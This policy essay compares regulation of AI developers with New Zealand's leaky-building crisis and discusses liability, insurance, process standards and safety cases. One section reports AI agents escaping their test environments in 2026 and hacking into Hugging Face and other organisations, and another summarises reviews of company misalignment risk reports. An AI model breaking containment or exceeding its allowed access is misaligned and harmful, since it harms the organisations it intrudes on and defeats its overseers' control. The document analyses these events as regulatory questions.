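Estimates of the cost vary widely. The NZ Herald reports that the accounting firm PwC put it at NZ$11.3 billion in 2009, for between 22,000 and 89,000 homes. Mosley cites a later estimate of NZ$23 billion, and AUT's *NZ has a $2.5b building defect problem* gives NZ$47 billion. Owners in one Auckland complex of 61 townhouses, built around 2000, learned of the defects only in 2024. One unit had sold for NZ$850,000, and the next sold for about NZ$420,000. Mosley multiplies the difference by 61 to estimate a loss of NZ$26.2 million, which is rough because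 it is based on so few sales.

Those owners had no legal remedy, because New Zealand bars claims over building work after ten years. Mosley argues that this gives the industry a reason to make cladding that lasts ten years, although the building should stand much longer. He wants a tribunal that could ignore the limit when a whole system has failed. That would be fairer to owners, but builders would find it harder to insure against claims with no end date, and witnesses and records disappear over time.

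Even owners who discovered the leaks in time often had no developer left to sue. In an October 2002 addendum, Hunn and colleagues described developers liquidating their companies after finishing a project to avoid claims, and reported that "evidence of such practice abounds". Councils could not go into liquidation, and New Zealand's rule of joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole sum from any party that shares the blame. A council that had approved a defective building could therefore end up paying the developer's share as well. In 2015 the owners of the Oaks Shores apartments claimed NZ$160 million, but they did not sue the developer, which was in liquidation. Scoop's *Biggest Building Consent System Reform In Decades* quotes the government's estimate that, without a private settlement, local ratepayers could have faced increases of NZ$300 a year for 30 years.

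The certifiers had to carry insurance, but when the claims arrived, insurers stopped offering cover and many certifiers had to close, including the second largest in Auckland.

Scoop's *Building report ‘sobering’ says Minister* (2002) reports that George Hawkins, the minister responsible, said no building that complied with the code had yet been found to leak. This was true almost by definition, because the code required buildings to keep water out. But Hawkins was right that the difficulty lay in judging compliance. Officials had to predict from drawings whether a new kind of wall would stay dry for decades, and they lacked the knowledge to do it. A regulator that has to decide before release whether an AI model is "appropriately" robust is in a similar position.

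Hunn and colleagues, like most of the people they interviewed, wanted to keep the performance-based code. They recommended more prescriptive acceptable solutions that excluded sealed-face cladding in high-risk areas. The government largely did this. From 2004 its acceptable solutions specified treated timber in vulnerable frames, and soon afterwards a drained cavity behind cladding on riskier designs. A new Building Act in 2004 ended private certification, required councils to seek accreditation and created a licensing scheme for builders. Builders could still propose alternatives, but they had to provide better evidence.

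Detailed rules would probably not have prevented the leaks. May points out that Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble with cladding under more prescriptive codes. But Vancouver suspended the use of the cladding until Canada updated its code, and American regulators revised their codes. May thinks New Zealand would very likely have dealt with its leaks before they became a crisis if it had kept its old rules.

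A bill that the New Zealand government introduced in July 2026 would make each party liable only for its own share of a building defect. In the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026), the building minister argued that the existing rule makes parties with more money too cautious. On its own, the change would leave the homeowner, rather than the council, to cover a bankrupt builder's share. The bill therefore also requires warranties on new homes, with ten years' cover for structural defects, and insurance for architects and engineers, according to MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to Parliament* (2026). Legislators who want to divide liability between an AI developer and the small firms that build on its model will need similar protection for when a liable party cannot pay.

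### Negligence and strict liability for AI

The two main grounds on which a court can hold an AI developer liable for harm are negligence and strict liability. A developer is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, so the court has to examine its process: what it tested, what it knew and what it did about it. Strict liability is an outcome standard in the full sense, because the developer pays for the harm however careful it was.

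An advantage of negligence liability is that it spares a careful developer from paying for accidents it couldn't reasonably have prevented. But the court has to know what reasonable care is, and nobody knows that with much confidence for advanced models. Herbosch explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that machine-learning systems are unpredictable by design, because programmers let the system find its own way from input to output. A victim may struggle to show that a developer should have foreseen a failure, or which precaution would have prevented it. A developer that took every known precaution with a model nobody yet knows how to make safe would not be negligent unless the court decided that releasing the model was itself careless.

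Strict liability deals with this better because the developer has to weigh the remaining risk when it decides whether to release the model, and has a reason to look for precautions that no court has heard of. The main objection is that the developer pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. A developer whose free model helps thousands of small charities earns nothing from them, yet one serious accident could ruin it. Strict liability is also harder to justify for deliberate misuse, since the law doesn't usually make a knife manufacturer pay for stabbings. It seems most reasonable for harm that a model causes when used as intended, and for the few models capable of very great harm.

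The EU will soon have something close to strict liability for part of this. National governments have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after that date, into their own law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the case is too technical for the victim to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link. Victims normally have ten years to claim, but 25 for injuries that are slow to appear, so people who fall ill late have more time than under New Zealand's building law.

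Individuals can claim compensation under the Directive for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss, and companies cannot claim at all. In most countries, a developer can also avoid paying if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to find the defect, a defence that could matter a great deal for AI. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so national courts will continue to apply their own negligence rules.

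In the United States, liability for AI comes mostly from state law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and let her argue that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided that claim. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems.

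Others in Washington want to limit state regulation of AI. Herbosch recounts that the House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that obstruct innovation.

### Charging for near misses

Neither kind of liability can deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident shows that a developer took a catastrophic risk, the court would make the developer pay punitive damages for that risk, on top of compensation for the actual loss.

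Under the deterrence formula, punitive damages equal the expected harm divided by the chance that the developer has to pay them. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million. If there is a 10% chance that the same weakness will first cause a small accident that leads to a lawsuit, the punitive damages in that lawsuit should be $100 million divided by 0.1, or $1 billion. Before releasing the model, the developer would then face $100 million in expected damages, which it could owe without the catastrophe ever happening.

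This is an ingenious answer to the problem of harm that exceeds a company's assets, but a court would have to make a difficult estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If the judge believes the chance was one in 1,000, the damages are $10 billion, and at one in 100,000 they are $100 million. Nobody has data on how often such catastrophes happen, so expert witnesses could honestly disagree by a factor of 100 or more.

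American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would have to persuade them or a legislature to drop that condition. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the small accident did $5 million of damage, a $1 billion award would be 200 times that amount. The scheme also works only when a smaller accident comes first, because a model that behaves well until it does something disastrous would produce no earlier lawsuit. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, unless reporting them reduced the damages they owed.

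### Who would insure it

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models, so that money is available even if the developer is not rich. Because insurers might have to pay, they also have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones higher premiums.

The United States already requires each nuclear plant to buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. But the law caps the industry's liability at that amount, so the public bears the rest of the risk unless Congress makes someone else pay. Compulsory insurance for AI would probably need a cap too, because no insurer could promise to pay $1 trillion.

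Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. If they misjudge the risk, a careful developer may pay as much as a reckless one, and either may take less care once insured. When a licence depends on insurance, insurers can also close an industry by leaving the market, as the case of New Zealand's certifiers shows. That might be the right result for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but insurers might equally abandon useful medical software after one expensive year.

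Some insurers are already withdrawing from AI coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data firm Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, from general business liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. Insurers fear that one faulty model will cause thousands of claims on the same day more than they fear a single large claim.

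Since 2025 the start-up Armilla has offered businesses insurance through Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI system performs far below its initial level, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Such a policy depends on a measured result, as an outcome standard does, and an insurer can price it because ordinary errors are common. The largest developers have more trouble getting enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower. A $300 million payout would cover 0.3% of a $100 billion loss.

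### The Commission and the escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic model hacked into three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the incidents the first enforcement test of the AI Act.

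*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Office's first requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". One point was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

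Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson would say only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks, so the Commission would have to show that the companies did this badly, not just that the hacks happened. A successful break-in is good evidence of poor containment, but each company can answer that it took sensible precautions and was unlucky. The companies may also argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research and some lawyers say this covers models still in testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg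 that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Timing may also matter, because OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

A law that made developers pay for the losses when their models broke into computer systems would avoid most of these arguments. It would apply to models in testing as well as those on sale, and the victim would need to prove only the break-in and the loss. But the payment would be small if the loss was small, even if the same escape could have shut down a hospital. To make developers pay for that risk, a court would need something like Weil's damages for near misses, and a regulator would have to examine how the developer had contained its models.

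## What process requirements achieve, and how they can be tied to outcomes

A regulator that examines how a developer contains its models is enforcing a process standard. To enforce such a standard, officials don't have to count harms, trace them to a company or wait for them to happen. But they still need to know whether the required steps make anyone safer, and companies can game a planning requirement much as they can game a target.

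### The case for making companies manage their own risks

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based regulation of AI. They compare a fixed rule to a guardrail, which stays in one place, and a duty to manage risks to a dog's leash, which lets the dog explore but works only if someone holds it.

They argue that general-purpose models have too many uses for a regulator to foresee, and that models also differ in design and training data and change quickly. A fixed rule depends on the regulator already knowing the right action or result, and a wrong guess can do damage. For example, a ban on using race in a hiring model wouldn't stop the model from learning to discriminate by zip code, and it might stop the developer from checking whether the model does so.

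The company knows more about its model than the regulator does, so Coglianese and Crum would require the company to look for the risks. It would write down what the model is for, how it could fail and whom it could hurt. Then it would test the model, fix what it found, check that the fixes worked and repeat the process. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the plan and the data behind it. The duties would be heavier for more dangerous products and for those with a bad record.

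Coglianese and Crum would keep some fixed rules. A law could require a chatbot to give crisis line details when someone asks how to harm themselves, and AI-assisted brakes should still pass the ordinary brake test.

Coglianese and Crum illustrate the argument with a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly, and the person who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more night testing. That is possible, but before the crash the reviewer could have asked for many other tests instead.

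The example suggests that a regulator that knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to recognise a bad plan, which is a weakness in the argument. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which set out the general theory, recommends the approach for industries where firms vary widely and results are hard to measure. In those industries, it is also hard to tell whether the approach has worked.

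### Toxic chemicals and fruit juice

For evidence that management-based regulation reduces harm, Coglianese and Crum cite two studies, one of factories and one of fruit juice.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 American states that adopted laws in the 1990s requiring plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those under the new laws with those elsewhere. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production so that it created less pollution.

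Regulation scholars usually put the extra fall at about 30% and report that it faded after about six years. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* cites Bennear's study in a warning that the effects of planning rules may be hard to sustain. Once managers have dealt with the easy problems, planning can become a paperwork exercise. The figures also come from the plants' own reports and measure pounds of chemicals rather than danger to health, so a plant could improve its total by cutting large amounts of a fairly mild chemical.

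Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found a smaller effect from a related set of state programmes. These mostly offered advice, training, grants and awards, though some states also charged filing fees and penalised plants that failed to report. Bui and Kapon tracked nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that the programmes reduced annual releases by 11% to 15%. Knowledge seems to have spread between plants in the same industry, even across state lines. Fees and penalties affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

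The programmes did not require plants to plan, so they neither confirm nor refute Bennear's estimate. But they suggest that some of the benefit of a planning law may come from what it teaches companies. The leading AI developers know more than their regulators, so they would probably learn less from officials than a small metal-plating firm would, although they could learn from each other.

The juice rule followed a large outbreak of illness from apple juice in October 1996. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule, *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point* (2001), requires juice makers to identify what could contaminate their product, find the production steps where they can control it, and monitor those steps. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) applied a difference-in-differences method to national illness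 records from 1998 to 2008, comparing the change in a group affected by the rule with the change in a group that wasn't. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared well with its cost. Their estimate is an annual average over too few years to show whether the effect was fading.

The results of the juice rule also can't be attributed to planning alone. FDA's advisers had recommended a "5-log reduction performance standard" along with the plans, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations*, and the final rule included one. A juice maker could choose its method but had to show that it killed 99.999% of dangerous germs (a 5-log reduction), so its plan had to satisfy a test standard. Since 1998, FDA had also required warning labels on untreated juice, which may have persuaded some producers to start treating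 it.

FDA had less success with seafood, according to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account from a free-market research centre. Illnesses from oysters nearly doubled by 2011 despite a similar planning rule. There was no comparison group, so the rise doesn't show that the rule was useless, but the Mercatus Center's explanation is plausible. People eat oysters raw, so production had no step at which sellers could remove the contamination, and they could describe the hazard accurately without having any way to control it.

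Like the juice makers, AI developers know how to control some risks. They can stop a customer-service system from reading files it doesn't need, for example. But they don't have a reliable way to train a model never to deceive people, which puts them in the same position as the oyster sellers. A plan to prevent deception can therefore list the danger and the tests for it without including a control equivalent to pasteurisation.

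When the benefits of a planning rule are this uncertain, a regulator can still calculate how large they would have to be to justify its costs. FDA calculated that a later food-safety planning rule would pay for itself if it prevented about 157,000 illnesses a year, or 17% of the illnesses it targeted. An AI regulator could do the same for fraud or bad medical advice, though it would first need to estimate how often they occur.

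### Plans without action

Offshore oil workers use the term "pencil-whipping" for what the National Academies describe as extensive documentation that may have little to do with what people actually do. Inspectors can test a valve to confirm that it works, but they may have to watch a company's staff for weeks to confirm that it follows its written plans.

A planning rule can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. The National Academies cite a study of American rules on hazardous chemicals, which applied only to sites that held more than a certain amount. Some small firms moved chemicals elsewhere to get below the threshold, and some of those chemicals were then stored unsafely. AI laws also have thresholds, so a developer could stop training a model just short of the computing power that would bring it under California's SB 53, and release it even though it is nearly as capable as a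 model the law covers.

Other companies do the paperwork badly. Britain's Online Safety Act requires online platforms to assess the risks of illegal and harmful content. Reed and colleagues cite Ofcom's first-year review, which found that many platforms left out important information about governance and didn't clearly identify who was responsible for the assessment.

Careful monitoring can put a company at a legal disadvantage, as it can when companies are fined for each reported harm. Suppose one bank checks its loan software every week and finds that it rejects too many women, while a second bank with the same software checks once a year and notices nothing. The first bank may now have to suspend the software under the EU AI Act. Reed and colleagues point out that the finding can also show that the bank breached data protection law and financial regulation. The second bank can plausibly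 plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues conclude that companies "will naturally prefer ignorance" when they would learn of a harm too late to prevent it but early enough to be found at fault.

Requiring the same minimum checks from every bank would help, as it would with logs. A legislature can also add an outcome standard. If the regulator can count wrongful rejections in its own sample of applications, the second bank gains nothing by not checking for them.

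### How AI companies have kept their promises

Until recently, most of the process standards for AI developers were voluntary. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, with eleven companies scoring zero. The scores were based only on what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security that it kept secret would also have scored zero.

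Companies that write their own rules also get to interpret them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its framework's wording was ambiguous. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so SB 53 may encourage companies to write vague ones.

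The most detailed outside checks come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models. Anthropic periodically publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several. These reviews show what an independent reviewer can achieve and how much that depends on access.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned the report's use of a survey, because METR's research had shown that people's answers to similar surveys are poorly calibrated. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it. In a May 2026 note, METR said it expected Anthropic to amend the public report, so the review seems to have had some effect.

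Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under tighter limits when they reviewed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the report itself, in its internal version, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it did neither. Still, a reviewer who sees only the company's argument can find faults in its reasoning but not facts that the company left out.

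### The August report and the factor of two

METR had much better access when it examined another part of the August report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that a factor above two was plausible.

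METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public statement of "less than two" was true by that measure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

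On the same day, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable, since the danger in question is that AI progress goes too fast. METR was at least able to publish its main conclusions and say where its findings depended on redacted evidence.

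Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than "on what we have observed from current models".

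A threshold that includes expectations is sensible, because a company that waited for proof would act too late. But outsiders have much less evidence for checking what a company says it expects, or doesn't yet expect, than for checking an observed speed-up, which METR could compare with Anthropic's records. Anthropic also wrote the threshold and decided when it had crossed it.

METR could criticise the August report only because Anthropic wrote it and let METR see the private version. If a company had published two pages of reassurance instead, METR would have had nothing to correct. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had been sceptical of these reports, credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. If legislators want reports this detailed from every large developer, they will have to specify what the reports must contain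 and who can see the private versions.

### Four ways to join process to outcome

Legislators do not have to choose between inspecting a developer's methods and judging its results. They can make a result trigger a change in what the developer, or whoever supervises it, has to do:

| Arrangement | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Published performance figures | The company measures a result and publishes it | Customers, insurers and journalists respond, and a regulator may investigate |
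| Safety case | New evidence contradicts the company's argument that its product is safe | The company restricts the product until the regulator accepts a revised argument |
| Heavier duties after incidents | A serious incident, or a run of smaller ones | The company must do more testing and reporting, or get approval for its plans |
| Regulatory market | The clients of a private regulator cause too much harm | The government suspends or withdraws that regulator's licence |

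### Publishing the figures

The mildest way to tie process requirements to outcomes is to require firms to publish their outcomes. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public database. Bui and Kapon cite two studies that found strong evidence that this disclosure worked and two that found little or no effect. One of the latter found that total releases hadn't fallen, although the share released at the factory rather than elsewhere had changed.

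New York City's law on hiring software is a closer precedent, and few employers appear to have published the audits it requires. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that play a large part in a decision and lets each employer judge whether its tool does. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

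Published figures are useful only if someone can act on them. A passenger who reads that one company's robotaxis crash twice as often as another's can choose the safer company, but a job applicant can't choose which software screens the application. For hiring tools, the law would need to attach a consequence to the figures. For example, it could require an employer whose ratio falls below four-fifths to find out why and tell the city what it has changed.

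### Safety cases

When a regulator requires a safety case, a company has to persuade it that a system is safe enough for a particular use before operating the system. The regulator doesn't tell the company which tests to run. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or, for later systems, that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

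A safety case can include predictions that the regulator can check later. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to release because its filter misses no more than one in 1,000 requests for help with making weapons. If an audit after release finds that the filter misses five in 1,000, the argument no longer holds. The developer would have to restrict the model until it had improved the filter or found a better argument. The regulator could act on the failed prediction without waiting for an attack.

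Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Britain's offshore industry averaged about 0.7 deaths and 40 severe injuries a year from 2007 to 2015, according to the National Academies, while the United States, which relies mainly on detailed technical rules, averaged nearly four deaths and 241 injuries a year from 2009 to 2016. These figures are not comparable, so the difference between them is not strong evidence for safety cases. The American figures include helicopter crashes, which the British ones leave out, and the 11 deaths in the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 make up about a third of the American deaths.

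After Deepwater Horizon, the United States began to require offshore operators to run safety-management programmes as well. The National Academies say the effect is hard to determine because most drilling contractors are international firms that may already have run similar programmes to satisfy other governments. The American rule could therefore have changed little even on a very safe rig.

British officials review each offshore safety case before work starts, which takes a large staff of engineers and risk analysts. The American regulator struggled to hire such people because the industry pays more. It instead makes operators bring in accredited outside auditors, first within two years and then every three years. AI companies pay their researchers far more than governments can, so an AI regulator would have at least as much trouble hiring.

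The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them already want to reach the conclusion. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case completed the year before failed to deal with the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A developer with a finished model and impatient investors could easily make the same mistake. A regulator can pay a separate team to argue that the model is dangerous. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's February report are a good example of what such a team could contribute.

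### Heavier duties after an incident

Coglianese and Crum propose that the regulator respond to a poor record with stricter supervision. If a training method is known to produce models that leak private data, the regulator could demand more frequent monitoring, wider disclosure of test results or prior approval of the company's plans.

This arrangement lets the regulator act on weak evidence. Suppose a company's robotaxis normally injure one person a month, but one month they injure three. There is an 8% chance of three or more injuries in a month even if nothing has changed, so a large fine would be hard to justify. But requiring the company to run extra tests for three months would be reasonable, because a false alarm would waste only some time and money.

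American regulators did something similar to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended the company's permits. In 2024 the federal road-safety agency fined Cruise $1.5 million and ordered it to report more about its operations for at least two years, including its mileage, which other robotaxi companies don't have to report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis a few months later, so nobody learned whether the extra reporting made them safer.

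The agency fined Cruise for leaving the dragging out of its first reports. The case illustrates the main objection to this arrangement, which is that companies have a strong reason to play down incidents if an incident brings years of extra supervision. Concealment therefore has to bring a much heavier burden than the incident itself, and the regulator needs another way to learn about incidents, such as police reports or whistleblowers. Like Weil's damages for near misses, the arrangement also does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without a smaller incident first.

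### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger change. The government would decide which outcomes it wants and license private companies to act as regulators. Every AI developer covered by the law would have to hire one, but could choose which. Each regulator would write its own requirements and check that its clients followed them. The government would check whether those clients were achieving the required outcomes, and would suspend or revoke the regulator's licence if they were not.

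Private regulators could pay higher salaries than governments can, and they would have a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of testing models. A regulator with 50 small developers as clients would also have enough incidents across them to measure an incident rate, while a single small developer might not have enough for years.

Nobody has tried the full scheme for AI. England and Wales have something similar for lawyers, with a public board that oversees separate regulators for solicitors, barristers and other professions, but a lawyer's profession mostly determines which regulator applies. In California, SB 813, a bill Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The attorney general could have withdrawn a body's approval for several reasons, including significant harm caused by a model it had certified.

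Unlike Hadfield and Clark's proposal, SB 813 would have let developers choose whether to take part. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have weakened liability, the outcome standard that already applied to them, in exchange for an untested process. The bill stalled in committee. Fathom, a non-profit that supported it, has since promoted bills in other states for what it calls independent verification organisations. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits of the largest developers from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

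The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, as New Zealand's builders could when private certifiers competed for their work. Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient regulator would lose its licence when its clients did harm. That could work for robotaxi injuries or wrong medical advice, which happen often enough to be counted. But with catastrophes, a careless regulator and an excellent one would both have perfect records until the first disaster. The market for supervising the most capable models would also be tiny, and a private regulator with only two or three large clients would lose much of its income if one left.

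*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the regulators' incentives. It finds that paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire, because developers adapt to how closely the regulators look, and the regulators then have little reason to improve their methods. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. The government would then need enough experts of its own to check the regulators' work, although a shortage of such experts was one reason to hire private regulators. It could also assign regulators to developers at random, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors. This would stop developers from shopping for leniency, but it would also end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark expect to produce better methods.
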